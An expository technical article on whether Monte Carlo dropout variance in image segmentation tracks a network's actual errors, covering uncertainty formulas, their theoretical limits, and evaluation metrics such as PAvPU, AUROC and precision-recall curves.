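# Does the variance across stochastic forward passes track a model's actual errors? Monte Carlo uncertainty in image segmentation

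## What do repeated stochastic forward passes measure at each pixel?

Monte Carlo dropout estimates how uncertain a neural network's output is. It is common in image segmentation, which gives every pixel of an image a label. The network processes the same image many times, each time with a random selection of its parts switched off, so its output varies from run to run. Researchers plot this variation as a map with one value per pixel. Users often assume that the segmentation is probably wrong in the bright areas, where the output varies most.

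### Segmentation and its scores

Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel in an image to a class. The classes may be road, car, pedestrian and sky in a street scene, or tumour and everything else in a brain scan. Medical scans are often three-dimensional, with small cubes called voxels in place of pixels. Everything below about pixels also applies to voxels.

For each pixel, the network computes one raw score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and most users treat them as probabilities. With two classes, the network's prediction can be described by a single probability p that the pixel belongs to the object of interest, the foreground. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, so the pixel is labelled foreground when p is above 0.5. Valiuddin, van Sloun and colleagues (2025) note in *A Review of Bayesian Uncertainty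 Quantification in Deep Probabilistic Image Segmentation* that softmax outputs in modern networks rarely match true frequencies unless someone has checked and adjusted them.

Researchers judge a segmentation by comparing it with a reference label, usually drawn by a person. The error map marks the pixels where the two differ. The share of correct pixels is a poor score when the object is small. If a tumour fills 1% of a scan, a network that misses it entirely still labels 99% of the pixels correctly. Overlap scores avoid this problem. The Dice score is twice the area shared by the predicted and reference masks, divided by the sum of their areas. Intersection over union (IoU) is the shared area divided by the area that at least one of the masks covers. Suppose the reference mask has 100 pixels, the predicted mask has 80, and they share 72. Dice is then 144/180 = 0.80, and IoU is 72/108 = 0.67.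 Mean IoU averages the IoU over all classes. An uncertainty map is supposed to show where in the image the errors lie, which these scores do not.

### Dropout, during training and after it

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a large network to memorise its training examples. At each training step, it randomly sets some of the network's units to zero, often half of those in a layer, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one unit. In image networks, it usually removes whole feature channels, which are maps of where a layer has detected a certain pattern.

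After training, practitioners usually switch dropout off and scale the weights down to compensate. The full network then approximates the average of the thinned networks sampled during training, and it produces one fixed prediction per image.

In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed leaving dropout on at test time. They based this on Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over weights instead of one fixed set. After training, this distribution (the posterior) gives more probability to weights that explain the data well. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. Gal and Ghahramani showed that ordinary dropout training in effect fits a simpler distribution, in which random columns of the weight matrices are zero, to the posterior of a probabilistic model called the deep Gaussian process. Each run with a new dropout pattern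 then uses weights drawn from the simpler distribution, though researchers still dispute how close such draws come to the true posterior.

In segmentation the procedure goes as follows.

1. Train a network with dropout in some of its layers.
2. At test time, leave dropout on and hold everything else fixed.
3. Run the same image through the network T times, with a new random pattern each time, and store the probabilities at every pixel. Published studies commonly use between 10 and 50 passes.
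4. Average the T probabilities at each pixel and choose the class with the highest average. This is the segmentation.
5. Compute the spread of the same T probabilities at each pixel. This is the uncertainty map.

Step 4 averages probabilities instead of counting votes. If three passes give 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, the average is 0.57 and the pixel becomes foreground, although two of the three passes would have labelled it background. The error map in any later test shows the errors of this averaged prediction.

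Step 1 leaves open where to place dropout, and only the layers after the first dropout layer can vary between passes. Kendall, Badrinarayanan and Cipolla (2015) brought the method to segmentation in *Bayesian SegNet*. They found that dropout after every block of layers held back training too much, so they kept it in the central part of the network. Mukhoti and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, put four dropout layers in the middle of a much larger network. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, used dropout only just before the output layer. Each placement produces a different set of thinned networks, and so a different variance map for the same image.

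Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues (2026) give the most literal description of what the map contains in *Confidence is Not Reliability*. They added dropout to a brain-tumour network after training, a case the Bayesian argument does not strictly cover, and they interpret the result as the model's sensitivity to losing feature channels. A pixel is uncertain if its probability changes a lot when random channels are dropped. This description holds for any network with channel dropout, whether or not one accepts the Bayesian argument.

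### The formulas for two classes

Write p₁, p₂, …, p_T for the foreground probabilities that the T passes give at one pixel. Their mean is

m = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T

and their variance is

V = [(p₁ − m)² + (p₂ − m)² + … + (p_T − m)²] / T.

*Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives the same two formulas for a two-class problem in astronomy. Some software divides by T − 1 instead of T, which makes every value slightly larger but leaves the order of the pixels unchanged.

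The other common scores use entropy, a measure of how undecided a probability is. For two classes the entropy of p, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and it reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. Three scores follow from it:

- Predictive entropy is H(m), the entropy of the averaged probability.
- Expected entropy is the average of H(p₁), …, H(p_T), the entropy of a typical single pass.
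- Mutual information is predictive entropy minus expected entropy.

Mutual information is never negative, because entropy is concave and the entropy of the average probability is therefore at least the average entropy of the individual passes. Like V, it is zero exactly when all passes give the same probability.

### Where the variance sits in the total

Each pixel also has a label variance, which is easy to mistake for V. It is the variance of a label, 1 for foreground and 0 for background, drawn using the foreground probability from one of the T passes chosen at random. The label is 1 with probability m, so its variance is m(1 − m).

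A few lines of algebra connect the two. The average of pₜ(1 − pₜ) over the passes equals m minus the average of pₜ². The variance V equals the average of pₜ² minus m². Add them, and the squares cancel:

m(1 − m) = average of pₜ(1 − pₜ) + V.

Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, derive the same identity from the law of total variance. The average of pₜ(1 − pₜ) is the variance that would remain in the label even if one knew which pass had produced it. V, the variance over passes, is the additional variance from not knowing the pass, so it measures only the part of the total that comes from disagreement between passes.

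Since neither term on the right of the identity can be negative, V cannot exceed m(1 − m). This limit is 0.25 when the mean is 0.5 and 0.0475 when the mean is 0.95.

Three hypothetical pixels show how much the scores can differ. At pixel A, every pass gives a foreground probability of 0.5. At pixel B, half the passes give 0.1 and half give 0.9. At pixel C, every pass gives 0.95, so the network labels it foreground, but the reference label is background.

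| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, m | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Label variance, m(1 − m) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0475 |
| Average of pₜ(1 − pₜ) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0475 |
| Variance over passes, V | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Predictive entropy (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Expected entropy (bits) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |

Pixels A and B both have a mean of 0.5. If that probability is well calibrated, the network will be wrong about pixels like A half the time. Yet V is zero at A, its lowest possible value, because every pass outputs 0.5. Predictive entropy is at its maximum for both pixels.

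The model mislabels pixel C, but its variance is also zero and its predictive entropy is low. No other formula applied to the T outputs could distinguish it from a correctly labelled pixel at which every pass gives 0.95, because the T numbers are the same.

### Names that cover more than one quantity

Papers sometimes confuse V with m(1 − m). Maganti prefers mutual information to variance, arguing that variance is a symmetric, single-peaked function of the mean and is therefore high near 0.5 whether or not the passes agree. This is true of the label variance, m(1 − m), but not of V, the variance over passes. Pixels A and B, for example, have the same mean, but their variances over passes are 0 and 0.16. For test-time augmentation, which runs the network on flipped and rotated copies of the image, the same paper measures uncertainty by the variance over the copies. The objection does not apply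 to that variance either, because it is the same kind of quantity as V.

"Predictive variance" is also ambiguous. The astronomy paper uses it for V, while *Uncertainty Estimations by Softplus normalization in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) uses it for the total label variance, of which V is one of two parts. The quickest check is whether the formula contains differences between single passes and their mean. A formula that needs only the mean cannot measure disagreement between passes.

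Entropy has the same problem. In *Bayesian QuickNAT*, a system that divides brain scans into anatomical structures, Guha Roy, Conjeti and colleagues compute a voxel score they call entropy by summing −p log p over all passes and structures. That sum is T times the expected entropy. They interpret a low value as a sign that the prediction hardly changes when different units drop out, but the score doesn't compare the passes with each other. It ranks pixel A, where the passes are identical, above pixel B, where they differ. *A Quantitative Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Maps Applied to Multi-Class Segmentation* (Camarasa, Bos and colleagues, 2021) includes another entropy, computed from the histogram of the passes' probabilities, which does respond to spread.

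V and mutual information both measure disagreement, but on different scales. If half the passes give 0.46 and half give 0.54, the variance is 0.0016 and the mutual information is about 0.005 bits. If the two values are 0.01 and 0.09 instead, the variance is the same, but the mutual information rises to about 0.028 bits, six times as much, because entropy changes fastest near 0 and 1. Sale and colleagues consider this a flaw in mutual information because they think shifting a set of predictions without changing its spread should leave this kind of uncertainty unchanged. One could also argue that 1% and 9% disagree more than 46% and 54% do, so the measure should rise. The choice of measure affects how pixels rank by uncertainty, so it can affect any test of whether the score finds errors.

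### More than two classes

With many classes, each pass gives one probability per class, and m(c) is the average probability of class c across passes. Predictive entropy becomes −Σ m(c) log₂ m(c), summed over the classes. Expected entropy applies the same formula to each pass's probabilities and averages the results, and mutual information is again predictive entropy minus expected entropy.

Variance has no single natural extension to multiple classes, since each class has its own variance. Kendall and colleagues average these variances over the classes, while Sale and colleagues add them up. The two versions differ by a constant factor, the number of classes, so they rank pixels identically. But the size of the average depends on how many classes the dataset has. Suppose half the passes assign a pixel probability 0.9 for road and 0.1 for pavement, and the other half assign the reverse. Road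 and pavement each have variance 0.16, and the other classes have zero variance. The class average is 0.029 for a dataset with 11 classes and 0.009 for one with 37, although the disagreement is the same. A threshold on the average chosen for one dataset is therefore of little use on another with a different number of classes.

The identity also holds for each class separately and for the sums over classes. The 2018 softplus paper gives a fuller matrix version, whose off-diagonal entries show which classes gain probability when others lose it from one pass to the next.

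All of these maps treat each pixel separately, so they don't show whether pixels change together. Some passes might miss an entire small lesion, or passes might disagree along the edge of a large one, and the per-pixel variances could look similar. Guha Roy and colleagues therefore also compare whole masks across passes. They measure how much a structure's volume varies, the average Dice score between pairs of passes, and the area that all passes share divided by the area that at least one covers.

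### Ambiguous data and missing knowledge

Researchers divide uncertainty by its source into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, such as a blurred boundary, sensor noise, or a voxel that contains both tumour and healthy tissue, and more training images would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more training examples reduce. A model may have this kind of uncertainty about cyclists, for instance, if they were rare in its training set.

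Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, distinguished aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in image tasks. On road scenes, they found high aleatoric uncertainty along object boundaries and far from the camera, and high epistemic uncertainty at visually difficult pixels. In one example, where the network missed a footpath, only epistemic uncertainty was high. They used dropout passes to estimate only epistemic uncertainty. To estimate aleatoric uncertainty, they trained the network to output a noise level for each pixel and added random noise of that size to the raw scores before the softmax.

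Their formula for regression, where the network predicts a quantity such as depth, has the same form as the identity above. The total variance is the average noise level that the passes predict plus the variance of their predictions. In segmentation, pₜ(1 − pₜ) corresponds to the noise, so Sale and colleagues assign its average to aleatoric uncertainty and V to epistemic uncertainty. Wong and colleagues interpret the entropy scores similarly, attributing expected entropy to ambiguity in the image and mutual information to a gap in the model's knowledge.

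These assignments assume that each pass's probability correctly reflects the ambiguity in the image, and often it does not. A network that has rarely seen a certain kind of lesion may output 0.5 in every pass. The formulas would attribute this to ambiguous data, although the cause is too few training examples. Valiuddin and colleagues call the separation of the two kinds of uncertainty mostly theoretical and very hard to achieve in practice. They also cite the older observation that an uncertainty may be aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another. For example, adding a new type of scan might settle a boundary that more scans of the old type never could.

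Kendall and Gal observed that large training sets remove most epistemic uncertainty but leave aleatoric uncertainty. If V measures the epistemic part, it should shrink as the training set grows, even along blurred boundaries where the network keeps making mistakes. It should remain large for images unlike any in the training set, which Kendall and Gal found could not be identified from aleatoric uncertainty alone.

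## Why should the variance follow errors, and why might it not?

The argument that the variance should follow errors starts from how dropout training works. Each step computes the loss, a measure of how far the output lies from the reference label, for a single thinned network. Over many steps, the optimiser minimises the average loss across all the thinned networks.

For a squared-error loss, that average splits into two parts. At a pixel with label y, which is 1 for foreground and 0 for background,

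average of (pₜ − y)² = (m − y)² + V.

The optimiser can reduce this sum by moving the mean towards the label or by bringing the passes closer together, so it pushes V down at the training pixels. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (Verdoja and Kyrki, 2020) builds on the same split. Most segmentation networks train with cross-entropy instead, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The effect is similar because the average cross-entropy of the passes is at least the cross-entropy of their mean, with equality only when the passes agree on that probability.

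Nothing pushes V down at inputs unlike the training images, so the thinned networks should agree where the training data determine the answer but may disagree elsewhere. If errors are also more common elsewhere, high variance can indicate them. Mukhoti and Gal expect a confident model to be right. A wrong model should therefore be uncertain, but an uncertain model may still be right, for instance about a class that was rare in training.

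The weak step is the assumption that the thinned networks will disagree where the training data allow different predictions. They share one set of weights from one training run, so they may all extrapolate in the same way.

### A lower bound on the chance of error

For two classes, one extra assumption turns the variance into a statement about errors. Suppose the averaged probability is calibrated, so that of all pixels with mean m, a share m really are foreground. Call the chance of error e. The predicted label is the more probable class, so e is the smaller of m and 1 − m, and in both cases m(1 − m) = e(1 − e). Since V cannot exceed m(1 − m),

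V ≤ e(1 − e), and therefore e ≥ (1 − √(1 − 4V)) / 2.

A variance of 0.09 implies at least a 10% chance of error, and 0.16 implies at least 20%. At the maximum variance, 0.25, the chance is exactly 50%. For small variances, the lower bound on the chance of error is close to the variance itself. When the variance is near zero, the chance of error can be anywhere from 0 to 50%. With more than two classes, the same bound holds for the variance of the predicted class's probability.

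Even with perfect calibration, variance can rank pixels in the wrong order. If 90% of the passes give a pixel a foreground probability of 1 and the other 10% give 0, the mean is 0.9, the variance is 0.09, and the label is wrong 10% of the time. Pixel A in the earlier table has zero variance, yet its label is wrong half the time. Sorting by variance therefore ranks the first pixel as more likely to be wrong than pixel A.

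If the network is overconfident rather than calibrated, errors are more frequent than m suggests, so the bound still holds but may be far too low. If the network is underconfident, the bound can fail. Suppose half the passes give 0.2 and half give 1, so that m is 0.6 and V is 0.16. The bound implies at least a 20% chance of error, yet the averaged label might be right at 98% of such pixels. A high dropout rate can cause this, because it makes every thinned network less accurate while the average stays on the correct side of 0.5.

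Calibration over all pixels also does not justify applying the bound to the bright areas alone. Suppose a group of pixels has a mean of 0.9 and, as calibration requires, 10% of them are wrong. Half of the group has a variance of 0.05 and the other half has none. All the errors could fall in the half with no variance. The other half would then have no errors, and the bound of about 5% would be false for it. Overall calibration supports only the weaker claim that the error rate over all pixels is at least the average variance, since e is at least e(1 − e).

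### Ambiguous images, gaps in knowledge and shared mistakes

Some errors occur because the image is ambiguous. *Stochastic Segmentation Networks* (Monteiro, Pawlowski and colleagues, 2020) used lung scans in which four radiologists had outlined nodules. On average, 1.6 of the four annotations per slice were empty. When some annotations of a slice are empty and others are not, any prediction contradicts at least one of them.

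They also built a toy version, a line of 21 pixels with two equally likely reference masks that differ only in the middle third. The loss is lowest when the network outputs 0.5 for the middle pixels on every pass, so these pixels have no variance, like pixel A. Verdoja and Kyrki saw a similar result when they trained a small network on values scattered around a constant. The optimiser set the weights to zero and stored the constant in the last layer's bias, a fixed number added to the output, so every pass gave the same output.

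Real segmentation networks do vary at ambiguous pixels, and the softmax is one reason. It is steepest near 0.5, so the same disturbance to the raw scores moves the probability most there. For small disturbances,

V ≈ [m(1 − m)]² × S,

where S is the variance, over passes, of the gap between the two raw scores. The factor in front of S is about 28 times larger at a mean of 0.5 than at 0.95. Even if dropout disturbed the raw scores equally at every pixel, the variance map would be bright along blurred boundaries and dark inside large objects. The variance can thus follow boundary errors without measuring any lack of knowledge. In that case it adds little to the averaged probability, which already shows where the network is undecided.

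The method is meant to catch errors that come from gaps in a network's knowledge. A network trained on adults might be wrong over large areas of an infant's scan, and the hope is that its thinned versions would be wrong in different ways. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) tested this hope on simple regression problems in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*. They trained small networks on points from a known curve, leaving out all points in the middle, and compared the dropout variance with the uncertainty from two reference methods. These were a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose exact posterior can be computed, and a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled by a slower and more accurate procedure. Uncertainty rose inside the gap for both references, but the dropout variance stayed about the same across the whole range. In a two-dimensional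 version with a hole in the data, the dropout network made large errors in the hole, with no more variance there than elsewhere.

Pooling dropout networks trained from different random starting points restored much of the expected pattern, because separate training runs disagreed most where data were missing. The networks had two small hidden layers, and Djupskås and colleagues call for further experiments before anyone rejects the method. Still, the result shows that missing data do not always produce disagreement.

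All the thinned networks share some mistakes. If annotators always left out the faint rim of a tumour, every thinned network learns to leave it out, and a network that shrinks its input too early may lose thin vessels on every pass. In the formula for squared error, such mistakes contribute to (m − y)² but not to V. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, use the term model discrepancy for cases where the true process lies outside the set of functions that the model can represent. Uncertainty over the model's weights cannot account for this discrepancy.

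*Position* (2025), a critique of current methods, concludes that spread-based estimates should count only as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty, and that bias should be checked separately on held-out data. In reply, *Can we trust our models?* (2026) proves that a model whose spread is calibrated cannot also express its bias through that spread, but adds that the spread can still be trusted locally, for the part of the uncertainty it does describe. In both papers, the variance does not capture mistakes that all the passes share.

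The three sources overlap in practice. A noisy scan is more ambiguous, and it may also differ from the training scans. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) notes that poor image quality can increase disagreement among programs that outline the same brain structure, so neither variance nor mutual information corresponds cleanly to one source.

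### Does the variance shrink as data grow?

Ian Osband argued in a 2016 workshop paper that, with a fixed dropout rate, the variance need not shrink with more training data, as a measure of missing knowledge should. Verdoja and Kyrki corrected and extended the derivation, which uses a network reduced to a sum of K weights, each dropped with probability r. Its only task is to predict the average ȳ of n training values. With squared error, the best common weight and the resulting variance over passes are

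w = ȳ / (K(1 − r) + r) and variance = K r(1 − r) w².

The number of training values, n, appears in neither formula. For 500 weights and an average of 10, the variance is 0.05 at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 0.20 at a rate of 0.5. When Verdoja and Kyrki trained such networks, raising the rate from 0.2 to 0.5 more than tripled the measured variance, while making the training values ten times noisier changed it far less.

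Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) generalised the objection in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that, for any network, copying every training example any number of times leaves the distribution of dropout outputs unchanged, because the training objective is an average over examples. They call the result somewhat contrived. It also assumes a fixed penalty on large weights, whereas the Bayesian argument requires that penalty to weaken as the dataset grows.

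In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accepted the problem and proposed learning the dropout rate during training. They point out that with a fixed rate, a network can reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, which would ruin its predictions. One term of their objective rewards fitting the data, and the other pushes the rate towards 0.5 with a strength inversely proportional to the number of training examples. The rate therefore stays high when data is scarce and falls as the training set grows.

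They tested this on 10 to 10,000 noisy points from a straight line. As the data grew, the spread shrank and the learned rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. That is the right direction, but a rate of 0.2 or more is still a lot of randomness for a straight line and 10,000 points.

*Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, proves that the best dropout rate goes to zero as data become unlimited, but only for linear regression. It also reports a deeper network whose objective was best at a rate of 0.5, although no dropout gave better predictions on test data. Osband and colleagues add that learning the rate does not guarantee how fast the spread approaches the exact answer.

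Many users choose the dropout rate for a different purpose. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) describes dropout passes as an approximation to Bayesian inference and sets the rate at 12.5% because that maximised accuracy. This choice also determines the size of the variance.

This objection matters less for finding errors, because it concerns the overall size of the variance. A variance that is four times too large at every pixel still ranks the pixels in the same order. The size does matter when applying a fixed threshold or comparing networks trained on different amounts of data.

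### Which patterns of variance can dropout produce?

A limit on where the variance can be high is more serious for ranking. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved one in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. If dropout acts on the hidden units but not on the inputs, the variance of the output is a convex function of the input, so between any two inputs it cannot exceed the larger of the variances at those two. A network with low variance on two clusters of training data must therefore have low variance everywhere on the line between them, however large the gap.

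The proof is short. Each hidden unit i has an activation hᵢ, which depends only on the input, and an output weight wᵢ, which dropout randomly sets to zero. Because the units drop out independently, their variances add up:

output variance = r(1 − r) × (w₁²h₁² + w₂²h₂² + …).

Each squared activation is convex in the input, so their sum is too. This limit holds for any choice of weights, so a better optimiser cannot remove it. Exact inference in the same model does produce high uncertainty between clusters, so the dropout approximation causes the limit.

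The limit disappears with two or more hidden layers. Foong and colleagues proved that such dropout networks can approximate any continuous pattern of variance. After training on a small dataset with two clusters, however, dropout networks of various depths often understated the standard deviation between the clusters by a factor of ten.

The failure also had practical consequences. In a test on ship-engine data, they added 50 training points for each model, one at a time, always picking the point where the model's variance was highest. A dropout network with one hidden layer ended with a test error of 0.69, against 0.22 when the points were chosen at random. With three hidden layers, choosing by variance was slightly better than random, at 0.38 against 0.43. With exact inference in a very wide network, choosing by variance cut the error from 0.12 to 0.04.

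Foong and colleagues consider their results most relevant to regression with few input variables. Images have thousands, and a new scan rarely lies between two training scans in any useful sense. Part of their argument still applies to segmentation networks with dropout only before the output layer, as in Maganti's experiments. For two classes, the variance of the gap between the raw scores follows the same formula, with hᵢ as the activation of channel i at that pixel and wᵢ as the difference between its two output weights. One ordinary forward pass is enough to compute this variance. It is large where heavily weighted channels respond strongly, and small in unfamiliar tissue that triggers only weak responses.

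### Is it Bayesian, and does that matter?

Le Folgoc and colleagues largely reject the claim that Monte Carlo dropout is Bayesian. Dropout on P weights can produce at most 2ᴾ different networks, each a copy of the fitted network with some weights set to zero. The dropout procedure determines where the resulting distribution has its separate peaks, so they reflect neither the data nor the true posterior. In a regression problem with ten weights, Le Folgoc and colleagues listed all 1,024 models that dropout could produce, and none matched the true one. The method therefore gave the true model a probability of zero, whereas the smooth distributions they tried gave it a positive density. They also note that the data never update the rule that generates the random masks.

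In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) show a further problem with the derivation itself, which is that parts of the underlying theory are ill-defined, including the quantity that training is supposed to optimise. Ghahramani was one of the two people who proposed MC dropout.

The zero-probability result is weaker evidence against error detection than it sounds. Any finite collection of networks misses the exact true weights, so a deep ensemble would fail the same test. Users of an uncertainty map need the outputs to vary in the right places, whether or not the weights follow the right distribution. Foong and colleagues judge methods by their outputs for this reason. Their result and the flat variance that Djupskås and colleagues found are therefore stronger evidence against error detection.

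Another reply is to keep the method without the Bayesian claim. The variance is then a sensitivity test, as Wong and colleagues describe it, and experiments have to show whether it is useful. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) offers a more exact version. A Rashomon set is the collection of models whose loss is within a chosen margin of a reference model's, and dropout can sample it with little computation. High variance then means that nearly equally good models disagree about this input. Ordinary dropout also produces clearly worse models, and on a credit-approval dataset the paper found that including them overstated the variance. This interpretation needs no posterior, but it gives no theoretical reason to expect errors where the variance is high. Foong and colleagues leave open how far the practical successes of such estimates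 come from any resemblance to exact inference.

### Recent attempts to separate the two uncertainties

The usual formulas may not separate missing knowledge from other sources of uncertainty well enough for users to act on the variance directly, for example by collecting more scans of the kind that caused it. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) notes that estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty often correlate strongly because both come from the same predicted probabilities. The softmax effect described above is one way this can happen, since V and the average of pₜ(1 − pₜ) both tend to peak when the predicted probability is near 0.5. The paper instead trains one part of a network to predict reducible error and another to predict disagreement between annotators. On five benchmarks, this greatly reduced the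 correlation without making the predictions worse.

Most earlier segmentation tests, including the large ValUES comparison, examined models of ambiguity and models of missing knowledge separately. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) argues for testing them in combination.

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* that no definition of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is universally accepted. They released 13 partly synthetic datasets with known posteriors, so that others can compare an estimate with the true value. Segmentation datasets have reference labels but no known posterior, so researchers who want a direct check there have to compare the variance with the error map.

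## How can one test whether high-variance pixels contain more errors?

The test compares an image's variance map with its error map. It needs labelled images that the model was not trained on.

1. Choose the segmentation to judge, normally the averaged prediction.
2. Build its error map, with 1 for a wrong pixel and 0 for a right one.
3. Compute the variance at every pixel from the stored passes.
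4. Decide which pixels count: the whole image, the object, or a band around its edge.
5. Score how well the variance separates the 1s from the 0s.

Saumya B (2025) tested this on brain tumour scans in *An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty-Error Correlation*. The study ran a U-Net, a common network for medical segmentation, 50 times on each scan with dropout on. It then correlated variance with error in each image separately, first over all pixels and then only along the edge of the predicted tumour.

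### Errors of which segmentation?

Some users take their segmentation from the ordinary network, with dropout off, and run the stochastic passes only to get an uncertainty map. The error map should then show the errors of that segmentation, not those of the averaged passes. This matters because the two segmentations differ mainly where the probability is near 0.5, and the variance tends to be high there. If the passes average 0.52 at a pixel and the ordinary network gives 0.48, the pixel is an error in one map and correct in the other.

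Variance, predictive entropy and mutual information from the same passes share one error map, so comparing them is fair. A comparison between dropout and another method is harder to interpret because each method produces its own segmentation, with its own errors. A weak network may make mistakes that are easy to detect with any uncertainty score.

Mistakes in the reference labels also end up in the error map. Dreissig, Piewak and Boedecker (2023), in *On the Calibration of Uncertainty Estimation in LiDAR-based Semantic Segmentation*, show an example from laser scans of traffic. The reference label for a group of points was "motorcyclist", but the network confidently labelled some of them "person" and the others "motorcycle". These points count as confident errors, although the network's answer is arguably right.

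### A worked example

Suppose a network mislabels 50 of 1,000 test pixels, and 30 of those errors are among the 100 pixels with the highest variance.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as uncertain | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Most scores are computed from these four counts. The next table compares this map with one that flags 100 pixels at random (using expected values) and one that flags nothing.

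| Score | Calculation | Variance map | Random map | Empty map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, flagged pixels | 30/100 | 30% | 5% | undefined |
| Error rate, other pixels | 20/900 | 2.2% | 5% | 5% |
| p(uncertain given inaccurate) | 30/50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| p(accurate given certain) | 880/900 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Uncertainty-error overlap | 2 × 30/(100 + 50) | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0 |
| PAvPU | (880 + 30)/1,000 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

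The variance map is informative, since a flagged pixel is about 13 times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one. Yet the empty map, which flags no pixels, has the best PAvPU, the share of pixels that are either right and unflagged or wrong and flagged. Flagging a wrong pixel raises this score and flagging a right one lowers it by the same amount, so flagging a group of pixels improves PAvPU only if more than half of them are wrong. Here 30 of the flagged pixels are wrong and 70 are right, so the score falls from 0.95 to 0.91.

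The two conditional probabilities are also easy to misread on their own. A map that marks every pixel as uncertain has a p(uncertain given inaccurate) of 1. For an accurate network, p(accurate given certain) is high whatever the map looks like. Dreissig and colleagues add that neither probability measures how often the network is confident when it is right. In the example, that share is 880/950, or 0.93.

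### Which pixels count

Adding 9,000 background pixels, all correct and with almost no variance, raises PAvPU from 0.91 to 0.99, although the map is no better at finding errors. The overlap stays at 0.40 and the error rate among flagged pixels stays at 30%, because neither calculation includes correct, unflagged pixels.

Medical images normally have large, easy backgrounds. For example, tumour made up about 1.7% of the pixels in Saumya B's training masks. A variance map can therefore score well on a test over the whole image mostly by being dark in the background and bright near the object. A test along the edge is harder because the variance has to separate the wrong parts of an outline from the right parts.

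Testing only a narrow region can also leave out errors. Saumya B took the edge from the predicted mask, so a tumour that the network missed completely has no edge and is left out of that part of the test. Restricting a test to the predicted object likewise excludes every missed pixel. A region that combines the predicted and reference masks, widened by a few pixels, includes both missed tissue and false alarms.

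The last choice is whether to score each image separately or to pool the pixels of all images. If blurry scans have high variance everywhere and also contain more errors, pooling would give a good score even if variance were unrelated to error within each scan. Scoring each image separately avoids this, but AUROC and correlation are undefined for an image with no errors. Neighbouring pixels also tend to be wrong together, so a million pixels from ten patients should be treated as a sample of ten, and margins of error should come from resampling patients, not pixels.

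### Error rate by bin, and correlation

The most direct test is to sort the pixels by increasing variance, divide them into, say, ten groups of equal size, and compute the error rate in each. If the variance tracks errors, the error rate rises from group to group. The same groups can be used to check the lower bound from the previous section, provided the averaged probabilities are calibrated within each group. The test does not give a single number for ranking methods, and the variance may differ very little between the lower groups.

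Correlation does give a single number. The Pearson correlation between the uncertainty u and the error map is

r = √(ε(1 − ε)) × (average u of wrong pixels − average u of right pixels) / s,

where ε is the error rate and s is the standard deviation of u over all pixels. It rewards a wide gap between wrong and right pixels relative to the overall spread. Because it uses the actual values, replacing the variance with its square root changes r, although the order of the pixels is the same. Spearman correlation uses ranks in place of values and avoids this problem. Both tend to shrink when errors are rare, which makes low values hard to interpret.

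### AUROC and precision-recall curves

AUROC is the fraction of all pairs of one wrong and one correct pixel in which the wrong pixel has the higher uncertainty, with ties counting as half. A random map scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. If the example's map records only whether each pixel is flagged, its AUROC is 0.76. AUROC depends only on how the pixels rank by uncertainty and does not automatically change with the error rate, so it is suitable for comparing networks with different accuracy.

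Pixel-level AUROC can stay high when an uncertainty threshold works badly. *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) tested a model on image types unlike its training data. On some of them, the model was uncertain about most pixels, including many correct ones, and PAvPU was low. AUROC stayed above 0.7 even on those image types and averaged 0.81 over all the datasets, so ranking pixels by uncertainty still helped separate errors from correct predictions.

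AUROC gives little information about how many flagged pixels are false alarms. In the example, 70 of the 100 flagged pixels are correct. A precision-recall curve accounts for these false alarms through precision, the share of flagged pixels that are wrong (0.30 in the example). Recall is the share of wrong pixels that are flagged (0.60). Lowering the threshold traces the curve, and the area under it summarises how well the map finds errors. *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation* (2025) uses this curve as its main test of whether uncertainty finds errors in satellite and aerial images.

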